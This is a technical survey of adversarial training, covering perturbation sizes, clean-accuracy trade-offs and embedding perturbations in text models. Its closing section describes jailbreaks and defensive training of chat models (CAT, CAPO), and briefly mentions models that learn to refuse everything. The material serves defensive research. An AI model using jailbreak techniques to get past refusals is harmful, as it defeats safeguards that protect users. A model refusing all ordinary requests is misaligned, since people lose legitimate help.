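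Goodfellow and colleagues saw this happen when they perturbed hidden layers. Networks with unbounded hidden units made their activations very large. Earlier researchers had reported that perturbations worked best in hidden layers, but their network used sigmoid units, whose outputs cannot exceed 1. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried rotating the hidden vectors instead of adding to them. A rotation changes a larger vector by a larger amount, so increasing the activations doesn't reduce its effect. They successfully trained maxout networks this way, but it regularised them much less than perturbing the input did.

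Word embeddings are learned weights, so a model can also reduce the effect of a fixed-size perturbation by making them larger. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by normalising the embeddings. For each entry of the embedding, they subtract the mean over the vocabulary and divide by the standard deviation, weighting each word by its frequency in the training data. If every embedding grows tenfold, the mean and standard deviation do too, so the normalised vectors stay the same. ε is then in units of standard deviations. The model has to repeat the normalisation as the embeddings change, because normalising only at the start would not prevent later growth. In principle, a rare word's vector can still grow, because it barely affects the frequency-weighted standard deviation.

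Miyato and colleagues used the same ε for texts of every length. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, an ε of 5, measured in L2 norm, worked well. The average review has 239 words, each with a 256-dimensional embedding, so the normalised input has a typical norm of about 247 and the perturbation is 2% of that. For a 20-word text, the same ε would be 7% of the input's norm.

Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017), in *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, removed this dependence on length. Their model labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and they set

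ε = α√D

where D is the number of entries in the whole sentence's embeddings. This gives an L2 step the length that a sign step of size α would have. With normalised embeddings, α is also the size of the perturbation as a fraction of the sentence's typical length. They tried values from 0.001 to 0.1 and settled on 0.01 for two datasets and 0.05 for the others. On this scale, the ε of 5 corresponds to an α of 0.02 for an average IMDB review, which is in the same range.

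Tying ε to D doesn't by itself stop the model from weakening the perturbation by enlarging its embeddings, because D is the number of entries and doesn't depend on their size. The rule works here because Yasunaga and colleagues also normalise the embeddings. They do the same in their baseline model, so the comparison isolates the effect of the perturbation.

### Choosing ε in practice

When adversarial training is used for defence, the expected attack determines the ε for testing, and only the training ε can be tuned. But ε is an ordinary hyperparameter when the aim is better generalisation. In both cases, it helps to first estimate how large a perturbation can get before the correct answer changes, because a larger ε isn't useful.

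Below that ceiling, a sweep of about five values of ε, each two to five times the last, is usually enough. The sweep should also include ε = 0 as a control and, if possible, random noise of the same norm. For each value, it helps to measure performance on clean inputs, on FGSM inputs and under a multi-step attack, using held-out data and several random seeds. The robustness figures are comparable only if every model is tested at the same ε.

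Only the multi-step figure reveals a collapse. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports that catastrophic overfitting in image classifiers became more likely as the step size grew and appeared first on examples with large gradients. Held-out data matter because the model can also overfit its training data. Miyato and colleagues found that their IMDB classifier eventually overfitted even on the task of resisting perturbations.

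The rule for choosing the final model should match the aim of training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy against ten-step PGD on validation images. This protects against a late collapse, but it may select an early checkpoint that still does poorly on clean images. Someone who wants generalisation should select on clean validation performance instead.

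Raising ε from zero over the first part of training, called warm-up, is a sensible precaution because an untrained model underfits and adversarial training makes underfitting worse. Smaller steps also keep the linear approximation more accurate. The case for warm-up rests mostly on this reasoning, so warm-up is worth testing against a constant ε. Robustness measured early in the schedule is a poor guide to the final model's robustness, because ε has not yet reached its full size.

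Another option is to mix perturbation sizes throughout training. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains CIFAR-10 classifiers on clean images and on images perturbed at several values of ε. The best mixture seems to depend on the network. Giving clean images twice the sampling weight of each perturbed level, rather than the same weight, raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 92.08% to 92.77% and its accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 43.45% to 44.85%. The same change raised a larger WideResNet-28-10's clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered its accuracy under attack from 48.27% to 46.63%.

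### How much clean accuracy image classifiers lose

Small perturbations can improve clean performance, as they did for the MNIST networks of Goodfellow and colleagues. But most photograph classifiers that resist strong attacks are less accurate on clean images than ordinary classifiers. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this difference in accuracy for 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. For 90 of them, he found a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture after ordinary training.

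| Dataset and test perturbation | Models | Mean difference in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 size 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ size 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ size 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ size 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points |

The CIFAR-10 rows are consistent with larger perturbations reducing clean performance more, since a full sign step at 8/255 is 3.5 times as long as the L2 budget of 0.5. The figures are approximate because the ordinary and robust models often had different training recipes and some robust models used extra data. The newest of these models dates from 2024.

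Pan and Yao compared training methods under more controlled conditions. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of 21 methods for 100 epochs, using the same optimiser and data augmentation and no extra data. The figures below are averages over three seeds. AutoAttack is a standard ensemble of four attacks.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against 50-step PGD | Accuracy against AutoAttack |
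|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.1% |
| N-FGSM, with a larger random start | 78.6% | 53.1% | 47.8% |
| GAT, a single-step method with a regulariser | 85.1% | 53.8% | 49.2% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% |

The paper's text doesn't state ε, although 8/255 is usual for this dataset. It also doesn't include an ordinarily trained network for comparison. Bunzel gives 93.02% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, which would put the drop in clean accuracy at about 24 points for plain FGSM, 11 for PGD and 8 for GAT.

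Plain FGSM loses the most clean accuracy and gains the least robustness, so a tradeoff with robustness can't explain most of the lost accuracy. The selection rule may explain part of it. If FGSM training collapsed at some point, the rule would have selected a network from before the collapse, which had not yet learned to classify clean images well.

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio et al., 2024) splits the error under attack into clean error and boundary error, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that an attack can push across the decision boundary. For plain FGSM, the AutoAttack error of 62.7% consists of 30.8% clean error and 31.9% boundary error. For PGD with weight averaging, the total of 49.5% consists of 17.6% clean error and 31.9% boundary error. The boundary errors are practically equal, so PGD's whole advantage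 in this comparison comes from better accuracy on clean images.

Pan and Yao describe a pronounced trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and their results on the harder datasets support this. On CIFAR-100, the single-step method SSAT had the highest clean accuracy, at 66.8%, but only 18.8% against AutoAttack, while PGD with weight averaging had 57.6% clean accuracy and 26.9% against AutoAttack. The pattern is much less consistent on CIFAR-10. GAT, which ranked eighth of the 21 methods against AutoAttack, beat N-FGSM on both measures, so it was evidently possible to improve one without giving up the other.

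### Underfitting and limited capacity

One explanation for the drop in clean performance is that robust classification is a harder task and the network is too small for it. The model must give the right answer throughout a region around each training point, so it needs a more complicated function. If this is right, the drop should be largest for simple models and shrink as models grow.

Goodfellow and colleagues saw underfitting, as predicted, when they perturbed the final hidden layer of a network, which left only a linear layer to resist the perturbation. Their best results with hidden-layer perturbations never involved perturbing that layer. On MNIST, enlarging the network turned a barely measurable gain from adversarial training into a clear one.

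For photographs, the evidence that larger networks lose less clean accuracy is mixed. In the mixed-ε experiment with equal sampling weights, the WideResNet-28-10 was more accurate than the ResNet-18 at every perturbation size, by 2.1 points on clean images and 4.8 points at 8/255. But larger networks are also more accurate after ordinary training. Bunzel lists 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which puts the larger network 1.8 points below its ordinary counterpart, compared with 0.9 points for the smaller one. These baselines come from other training recipes, and differences this small may not mean much, but they suggest that extra capacity improves clean accuracy after both ordinary and adversarial training without necessarily narrowing the gap between them.

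The average clean accuracy of the robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's collection rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. Better architectures and training methods recovered part of the lost accuracy, although ordinary classifiers also improved over the same period. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, a very large WideResNet, still had a clean accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

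### Perturbations that change the right answer

If two inputs have different correct labels and lie within 2ε of each other, some point is within ε of both. A classifier can give that point only one label, so it cannot be robust at both inputs. Adversarial training at such an ε teaches the model some wrong labels.

MNIST digits stay readable under L∞ perturbations of size 0.25, but at 0.5 an attacker could turn any of them into a uniform grey square. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 is about 3% of the pixel range and rarely affects what a person sees. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that images of different classes in standard datasets are further apart than twice the usual ε. Perturbations that change the correct label therefore explain little of the loss in clean accuracy on these photographs.

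A small perturbation to a word embedding is less certain to preserve meaning, because distance between word vectors is a poor guide to it. In the baseline model of Miyato and colleagues, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", even though the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Yasunaga and colleagues warn that a perturbation with α = 1, which is as long as the original embedding, could change the sentence's meaning.

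Much smaller values of α can also be risky if the gradient is concentrated on one word, because the whole L2 step may then fall on that word. In a 20-word sentence, the step's length is √20 × α times that of a typical word vector. At α = 0.01 the word's vector moves by 4% of its length, and at α = 0.1 by 45%. A practical check is to find the real word nearest each perturbed vector and see whether substituting it would change the correct answer.

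### Features that predict well but break easily

The remaining explanation is that ordinary classifiers rely on patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. A robust classifier has to give these up because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, "a feature must remain predictive after the allowed perturbation".

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) proved that this can make the loss of clean accuracy unavoidable. In its example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Each of d weak features is drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) set η to 10/√d and use an attack of size 20/√d, which is twice η.

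With d = 10,000, η is 0.1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all of them has a mean of 0.1y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker with ε = 0.2 can shift every weak feature against the label, which moves the mean of the average to −0.1y and makes its sign almost always wrong. A shift of 0.2 can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1, but that feature is right only 95% of the time.

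The theorem limits robust accuracy on this problem to at most 19δ for any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ. This limit arises because the attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. To exceed 95% on clean data, a classifier must follow the weak features over the strong one when the two disagree. They disagree on 5% of clean examples, where the strong feature is wrong, and on 95% of attacked examples, where it is right. Any clean accuracy gained by following the weak features therefore lowers robust accuracy by 19 times as much. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both.

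The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the norm of the attack. Suppose instead that every feature is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the strong feature has mean y, and 100 weak features have mean 0.1y. The best clean classifier weights each feature by its mean and is right 92.1% of the time. An L∞ attack of size 0.1 can cancel each weak feature's mean, so the best robust classifier ignores the weak features. Its clean accuracy is 84.1%. Under attack, its accuracy is 81.6%, compared with 73.8% for the clean classifier. Against an L2 attack, the same weights give the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy, so robustness does not lower clean accuracy. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) proves more generally that, for linear classifiers and two equally common Gaussian classes, robustness lowers clean accuracy unless the best clean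 and best robust classifiers point in the same direction after an adjustment for the covariance of the data.

Researchers disagree about whether photographs resemble these constructions. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* argues that they don't. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist, so the trade-off on image tasks is "not intrinsic". This argument doesn't apply to the Gaussian classes above because they overlap. The paper acknowledges that its conclusion holds for the whole distribution only if the available images are representative of it. Proving that such a classifier exists also doesn't show that gradient descent will find it from 50,000 training images.

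Evidence from adding data suggests that some of the loss is avoidable. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that adding unlabelled data to adversarial training improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. More data couldn't help if the loss came entirely from the distribution, as it does in the theorem.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, give the most optimistic theoretical result. They consider two classes and allow the classifier to be any region of the input space. Adversarial training then moves the decision boundary from that of the best clean classifier by at most a constant times ε if the clean boundary is smooth, or a constant times √ε if it has corners. They contrast this with the 2018 theorem, which they wrongly describe as a result about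 linear classifiers. It covers every classifier, so a more flexible one would not help on the theorem's distribution.

The two results are compatible. Morris and colleagues hold the distribution fixed, assume that it has a continuous density and study how the boundary moves as ε shrinks. The 2018 construction has a strong feature with only two possible values, and its ε is large enough to reverse every weak feature. The constants in the newer theorem also depend on the distribution and typically grow with the dimension, so the theorem gives no figure for a real dataset at 8/255. It measures how far the boundary moves, and even a small shift can misclassify many inputs if they lie close to it. The version for finite data requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, and for 3,072 pixel values at ε = 8/255 that number has thousands of digits.

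Tanner and colleagues take an intermediate position for linear classifiers on Gaussian data. They distinguish how useful a direction in the data is for predicting the label from how much of that usefulness remains under attack. Defending some directions lowers clean accuracy, while defending others does not. On this account, the drop in clean accuracy depends on which features the perturbation reaches as well as on ε, so two perturbations of equal length can affect it very differently.

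## Text models and perturbed word embeddings

Tokens are discrete, so Miyato and colleagues and most later researchers perturb the embeddings of a text, which are the rows the model looks up in a table, one for each token. They usually use the L2 gradient step instead of FGSM's sign step.

### The code path

One training update on a batch of labelled texts looks like this:

```
emb  = dropout(E[tokens])                   # look up rows of the table E
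loss_clean = L(model(emb), y)               # first forward pass
g    = gradient of loss_clean w.r.t. emb    # backward pass to the embeddings
g    = g * mask                             # 0 at padding positions, 1 elsewhere
norm = L2 norm of g, one value per text
δ    = detach(ε * g / (norm + tiny))        # tiny avoids division by zero
loss_adv = L(model(emb + δ), y)             # second forward pass
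h    = gradient of (loss_clean + λ * loss_adv) w.r.t. θ and E
update θ and E with h
```

With λ = 1, this is twice the mixed loss with α = 0.5. Both passes use the same looked-up vectors, with the same dropout applied. Miyato and colleagues got their best results by computing the perturbation after this dropout.

The mask keeps the perturbation off padding, the filler tokens that bring all texts in a batch to the same length. It matters when a recurrent network reads the padding or a random start adds noise at every position. Without it, part of ε would go to positions that hold no words.

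The program should compute the gradient norm separately for each text. If it took one norm over a batch of 32 texts with equally large gradients, each text would get a step of only ε/√32, or about 0.18ε, and the strength of the training would depend on the batch size.

### One occurrence or the whole row

The code above perturbs each occurrence of a token separately and leaves the embedding table E unchanged until the final update. Some programs perturb the table itself, which is convenient when a model accepts only token numbers. They copy E, run the ordinary backward pass, add an L2 gradient step to E, and run the model again on the same token numbers. After the second backward pass, they restore E from the copy and run the optimiser step. If the program doesn't restore E, every update leaves a perturbation in the weights that was chosen to raise the loss.

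Perturbing the embedding table differs from perturbing each occurrence of a token, because the gradient for a row of the table is the sum of the gradients at all occurrences of that token in the batch. Suppose "good" occurs in one review with gradient (1, 0) and in another with gradient (−1, 0). Perturbing the occurrences moves the two copies in opposite directions, and both moves raise the loss. In the table, the gradients cancel, so "good" doesn't move. Many language models also use the same table for input embeddings and for scoring the next word, so perturbing the table also perturbs their output layer.

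In *Adversarial Training with Contrastive Learning in NLP*, Rim, Heo and Choi (2021) perturb one randomly chosen word occurrence per sentence. They exclude numbers, symbols, single letters and word fragments, which they regard as meaningless targets.

### Dividing ε among the words

Suppose a text has two tokens whose gradients have L2 norms of 3 and 4, and ε is 1. The gradient for the whole text has norm 5, so dividing it by its norm moves the token embeddings by 0.6 and 0.8, and the whole step has length 1. Dividing each token's gradient by its own norm moves each embedding by 1, and the whole step has length √2.

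Normalising the gradient per token gives the best linear attack under a different limit, where each token can move by up to ε regardless of the others. The sign step follows the same reasoning but applies it to single entries instead of whole vectors. With per-token normalisation, a comma moves as far as the word that decides the label, and the perturbation's total length grows with the square root of the number of tokens.

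Miyato and colleagues normalise the gradient over the whole text, as do Sato, Suzuki and Kiyono (2019) in *Effective Adversarial Regularization for Neural Machine Translation*. Takase and Kiyono (2021), in *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training*, adopt the 2019 study's settings but give a formula that normalises each token's gradient separately. With ε = 1, that formula would give a 25-token sentence a perturbation of total length 5 instead of 1. Takase and Kiyono had Sato's code, so the difference may be only in the notation, but anyone who copies ε from a paper should check which normalisation it was used with.

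### Text classification

Miyato and colleagues used an LSTM with 1,024 hidden units. They pretrained it as a language model on labelled and unlabelled text, then trained it to classify. For each method they tuned only ε and the dropout rate on the embeddings. The baseline had the same pretraining and dropout but no perturbation. They also tested virtual adversarial training (VAT), which could also learn from the unlabelled text.

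| Test error | Baseline | L2 gradient step | VAT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film reviews | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
| Elec, product reviews | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| RCV1, news topics | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, short review snippets | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| DBpedia, Wikipedia categories | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | not reported |

The L2 gradient step lowered the error on all five datasets. On IMDB, the model misclassified 295 fewer of the 25,000 test reviews, far more than chance would explain. The evidence from Rotten Tomatoes is weaker because 1.1 points is about 12 of the 1,066 test snippets, although Miyato and colleagues averaged over five random splits. VAT made the Rotten Tomatoes classifier worse. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on nearly eight million unlabelled reviews outweighed the loss on fewer than 10,000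 labelled snippets.

On IMDB, Gaussian noise on the labelled reviews lowered the error by only 0.19 points, to 7.20%, while the adversarial step lowered it by 1.18 points. On MNIST, however, random perturbations had produced most of the improvement. An average IMDB review has about 61,000 embedding entries, and in so many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. VAT's result should be compared with noise on both labelled and unlabelled reviews, which alone lowered the error to 6.78%.

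The training also rearranged the word vectors. "Bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" in the baseline model and the 19th-nearest after adversarial training. Language-model pretraining places the two words close together because they fit the same sentences. Adversarial training favours separating them because the classifier must keep its prediction when the vectors shift slightly.

### Language models and the output embedding

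A language model scores each candidate next word by the dot product w·h, where h is a vector summarising the text so far and w is the candidate's output embedding. A softmax turns these scores, or logits, into probabilities. *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* (Wang, Gong and Liu, 2019) perturbs w instead of the input.

The worst perturbation then has an exact formula. To lower the true word's probability, the attacker minimizes (w + δ)·h. Under an L2 limit of ε, the minimum is at δ = −εh/‖h‖, which lowers the true word's logit by ε‖h‖. The method needs no extra forward or backward pass, so it adds almost nothing to the training time. It is closely related to FGSM training but isn't an instance of it, because it perturbs weights rather than an input.

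Suppose that ‖h‖ = 4, ε = 0.05, and there are two candidate words, the true one with a logit of 2 and the other with a logit of 1. The true word's probability is 0.731. The perturbation lowers its logit to 1.8 and its probability to 0.690, so the loss rises from 0.313 to 0.371. For the true word to remain the most probable, its logit before the perturbation must exceed every other by more than ε‖h‖, which is possible only if its embedding is more than ε away from all the others. Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.5% of the length of the word's own vector, so the guaranteed separation is small, but they measured larger distances between neighbouring words on one dataset.

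When they let gradients pass through the term ε‖h‖, the training error diverged within a few epochs, so they treat the term as a constant. They suggest that its gradient pushes ‖h‖ to grow. But the term lowers the true word's score, so its gradient would make ‖h‖ shrink, and the cause of the divergence is unclear. Detaching only the vector δ doesn't avoid the problem, because the gradient of (w + δ)·h with respect to h still contains δ, which is the gradient of −ε‖h‖. The program has to detach the scalar ε‖h‖ itself.

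| Test perplexity | Baseline | With perturbed output embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, AWD-LSTM | 57.30 | 55.01 |
| Penn Treebank, AWD-LSTM with mixture of softmaxes | 54.44 | 52.87 |
| WikiText-2, AWD-LSTM | 65.80 | 61.56 |
| WikiText-2, AWD-LSTM with mixture of softmaxes | 61.45 | 59.62 |
| WikiText-103, quasi-recurrent network | 33.0 | 31.6 |

AWD-LSTM is a heavily regularised LSTM, and the mixture of softmaxes is a more flexible output layer. In these rows, the typical probability of the correct word rises by 3% to 7%. The best results, 46.01 on Penn Treebank and 38.07 on WikiText-2, also relied on dynamic evaluation, which keeps updating the model on the test text while testing. Wang and colleagues also added fading Gaussian noise to the input embeddings because it sped up convergence. Their tables don't separate the effect of this noise from that of the adversarial term.

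There is less evidence about ordinary gradient steps on a language model's input embeddings. Movahedi and Shakery (2022), in *Generative Adversarial Training Can Improve Neural Language Models*, avoid these steps because they double training time. Instead, they train a small LSTM to produce the perturbations, which adds only about 20% to training time. With AWD-LSTM, they reached a perplexity of 55.46 on Penn Treebank and 62.65 on WikiText-2, slightly worse than the closed-form method. They report no gradient-step model for comparison.

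Rim and colleagues trained a small Transformer with an added loss on perturbed sentences. Test perplexity rose from 36.13 to 36.46 on Penn Treebank and fell from 22.42 to 21.67 on WikiText-103. Their own method adds a contrastive loss, which moves the model's internal vector for the perturbed token towards the vector for the clean one and away from those of randomly chosen tokens. On Penn Treebank, this lowered perplexity to 29.08 with 10 random tokens, but with 20 it was 36.85, worse than the baseline. On WikiText-103, the best result was 20.61, with 20 random tokens.

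The WikiText-103 results appear to contain a copying error, because the contrastive model with 10 random tokens has exactly the same validation and test perplexities as the model without the contrastive loss. The minus sign in the printed formula is also probably a misprint, since subtracting the gradient of the loss would make the prediction easier. Miyato and colleagues correctly use a minus sign because their formula takes the gradient of the log-probability instead.

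### Machine translation

A translation model has two sets of input embeddings, one for the source sentence and one for the translation so far. Sato and colleagues compared perturbing each set alone and both together, with ε = 1 and λ = 1. The table gives their English-to-German BLEU scores on 1,305 test sentences, averaged over five models. BLEU measures the overlap between a translation and a human reference on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

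| Perturbed embeddings | LSTM, L2 gradient step | LSTM, VAT | Transformer, L2 gradient step | Transformer, VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.98 | 23.98 | 25.19 | 25.19 |
| Source only | 24.90 | 24.75 | 25.16 | 26.00 |
| Translation only | 23.71 | 23.20 | 25.75 | 25.88 |
| Both | 24.78 | 24.92 | 25.78 | 26.06 |

Sato and colleagues conclude that perturbing both sides is consistently best and that VAT consistently beats the label-based step. Both claims hold for the Transformer, but not for the LSTM. There, the label-based step did better when it perturbed only the source than when it perturbed both sides, and on this test set it also beat VAT whenever only one side was perturbed. Sato and colleagues attribute VAT's advantage to label leaking, in which the model learns to infer the correct answer from a perturbation computed from that answer, but they do not test this.

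Other groups found gains of about the same size. Wang and colleagues' output perturbation raised a standard Transformer from 27.30 to 28.43 BLEU on a large English-to-German dataset, and a larger Transformer from 28.40 to 29.52. In *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (2021), standard adversarial training scored below two more elaborate regularisers on small translation datasets. Rim and colleagues' gradient-step model changed BLEU by −0.21 to +1.46 across four language directions, and their contrastive loss did not reliably improve on it.

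Takase and Kiyono found that simpler methods can improve translation at least as much as adversarial perturbations. They trained Transformers on 4.5 million sentence pairs and compared the VAT version of adversarial perturbations with word dropout, which replaces 10% of the embeddings with zeros, and random replacement, which swaps up to 10% of the tokens for others from the vocabulary. In the larger model, average BLEU was 26.88 without perturbation, 27.34 with adversarial perturbations, 27.52 with word dropout and 27.57 with random replacement. The adversarial version took three times as long to train as the unperturbed model, at an estimated cost of about $1,800 per run, while the simpler methods took no extra time.

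Adversarial perturbations did better when data were scarce. With 160,000 sentence pairs, they scored 36.09, compared with 35.64 for word dropout and 35.22 without perturbation. But when Takase and Kiyono gave word dropout twice as many updates, so that the training times were nearly equal, it scored 36.06, and combining it with word replacement scored up to 36.22.

They also tested scheduled sampling, which sometimes feeds the model its own predictions during training in place of the correct earlier words. This directly addresses the main weakness of teacher forcing, but the larger model gained only 0.11 points from it. Exposure to the model's own mistakes therefore doesn't seem to be the main source of improvement in these experiments, where disturbing the input in almost any way helped.

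### A single step for BERT

*Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2024) uses embedding perturbations as a defence. Its method, FAT, fine-tunes the text classifier BERT only on perturbed inputs, with one L2 gradient step of size 0.2 over the whole text.

Yang and colleagues conclude from a comparison of single-step and multi-step perturbations that the additional steps are redundant. They computed one perturbation of each type for each of 1,000 IMDB reviews and compared the signs of their entries. The signs agreed in over 90% of dimensions, both for an ordinary BERT and for one trained against a multi-step attack.

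Two vectors whose signs agree in 90% of positions would still be 37 degrees apart if all their entries had the same magnitude. Sign agreement also ignores magnitude, so it can't show whether the few entries that matter most agree, or whether the two perturbations raise the loss equally. Neither model had undergone single-step training, after which the two kinds of perturbation might diverge.

Yang and colleagues also found that a text's perturbations in successive epochs had the same sign in 77% to 97% of dimensions. FAT therefore starts each perturbation from a small random vector whose signs match those from the previous epoch. A variant recomputes the perturbations only every second epoch and reuses them in between, cutting training time by a quarter. Reuse requires storing the perturbations. For IMDB, with 25,000 reviews of 268 words and 768 numbers per word, full perturbations would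 take about 20 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

### Perturbed embeddings and real word changes

The main objection to treating this training as a defence is that a perturbed embedding usually matches no token, so no attacker could submit it. For this reason, Miyato and colleagues claimed only regularisation. Their perturbations are also small compared with the distance between words. A typical normalised word vector has length 16, and two such vectors at the baseline distance between "good" and "bad" are 13.6 apart. Their ε of 5, spread evenly over an average review, moves each word by 0.32. Even if the entire perturbation were applied to "good", it would move the word little more than a third of the way to "bad".

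This doesn't matter if the aim is better performance on clean text, which the error rates and BLEU scores measure directly. For robustness, the usual reply is that if a model's output changes little near each word vector, it may also change little when a similar word replaces the original. That is a guess about inputs outside the region covered by training, and only tests with real word changes can show whether it is right.

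Takase and Kiyono's test is evidence against the reply. They replaced 10% of the words in the source sentences with random words and scored the translations against the original references.

| Training of the larger Transformer | BLEU, clean source | BLEU, 10% of words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 26.88 | 17.80 |
| Adversarial perturbations | 27.34 | 18.08 |
| Word dropout | 27.52 | 18.56 |
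| Random replacement | 27.57 | 18.93 |
| Replacement with similar words | 27.37 | 23.13 |

The adversarially trained model lost 9.3 points and the ordinary model lost 9.1, so the adversarially trained model's small lead on the altered sentences comes entirely from its better clean score. But replacing a word with a random one often destroys the meaning, and even training on random replacements hardly helped, so the test is harsh for a method meant to provide only local stability.

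Attacks that use near-synonyms are a fairer test, and Yang and colleagues report large gains against them. TextFooler chooses substitutes whose word vectors are close to the original word's, while BERT-Attack uses words that a language model predicts for that position. Both attacks have access only to the classifier's output. The figures are accuracies under attack.

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Multi-step training | FAT with ordinary random start | FAT |
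|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 24.5% | 26.3% | 67.3% | 70.8% |
| IMDB, BERT-Attack | 20.3% | 21.3% | 49.8% | 55.1% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 20.5% | 37.2% | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| AG News, BERT-Attack | 6.5% | 32.8% | 48.6% | 48.0% |
| QNLI, TextFooler | 5.3% | 28.1% | 44.8% | 48.3% |
| QNLI, BERT-Attack | 3.5% | 24.0% | 28.1% | 33.0% |

The task in AG News is to sort news articles by topic, and the task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Clean accuracy stayed level or rose slightly on all three datasets. The reused signs may help a little, but each FAT figure comes from 800 texts and has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so several of the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance.

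The difference between multi-step training and FAT is harder to explain. If one step and several steps produce nearly the same perturbation, the number of steps can't account for the 41-point gap on IMDB. FAT trained for 30 epochs and the multi-step method for 10, which equalises the computation but gives FAT three times as many weight updates. Yang and colleagues also took the figures in the first two columns from an earlier paper instead of rerunning those models, so differences in the attack settings may have contributed.

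None of the figures for their test with GBDA, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for altered text, were copied. Under this attack, accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning was 0.4% on IMDB, 0.4% on AG News and 16.3% on QNLI. FAT raised these to 46.8%, 26.5% and 42.3%. This is the best evidence here that training on vectors that match no word can protect against changes to real words, at least for a small classifier. It conflicts with Altinisik and colleagues' finding that altering the training text protects sentiment classifiers better than perturbing embeddings, although the two studies used different methods and attacks.

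In the same test, Yang and colleagues included Flooding-X, which perturbs nothing and only keeps the training loss from falling to zero. It reached 40.0% on IMDB, 16.3% on AG News and 47.8% on QNLI, where it beat FAT. Much of the resistance to changed words may therefore come from preventing the classifier from fitting its training data too closely, rather than from the perturbations themselves. The same effect makes embedding perturbations useful on clean text.

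## Large language models trained to refuse under perturbation

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can often get an answer by rewording the request or adding text to it. Adversarial training against these attacks, known as jailbreaks, needs a steady supply of new ones, and searching for them in text is slow. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) reports that R2D2, an earlier method that trains on text attacks, takes 2,570 forward and backward passes per attack. The paper's own method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), perturbs the embeddings of the request instead and takes 20 passes.

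### The loss term by term

Each harmful training example consists of a request x, a harmful answer ŷ and a refusal y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". Training first looks for a perturbation δ of the request's embeddings that makes the harmful answer more probable, moving each token by at most ε in L2 norm. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −0.5 · log p(y | x + δ) + 0.5 · log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y_u | x_u)

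The first term rewards the model for refusing the perturbed request. The second penalises any probability the model still assigns to the harmful answer. The third is the usual language-model loss on an unperturbed, ordinary request x_u and its answer y_u. The R2D2 paper found that without such a term a model could learn to refuse everything. CAT uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

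The second term has no lower limit. Cutting the harmful answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the term by as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%. Models in which this term fell very low stopped answering ordinary requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues almost switch the term off once it falls below −5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7%.

Their second method, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), needs no ordinary requests. It compares the trained model p with the original model p₀:

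h = log( p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x) ) − log( p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x) )

The loss is (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so training pushes the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's toward about 7.4 times its value in the original model. Exceeding that target does not reduce the loss further. The printed objective has a minus sign before the square, which is probably a misprint because it would drive h away from its target.

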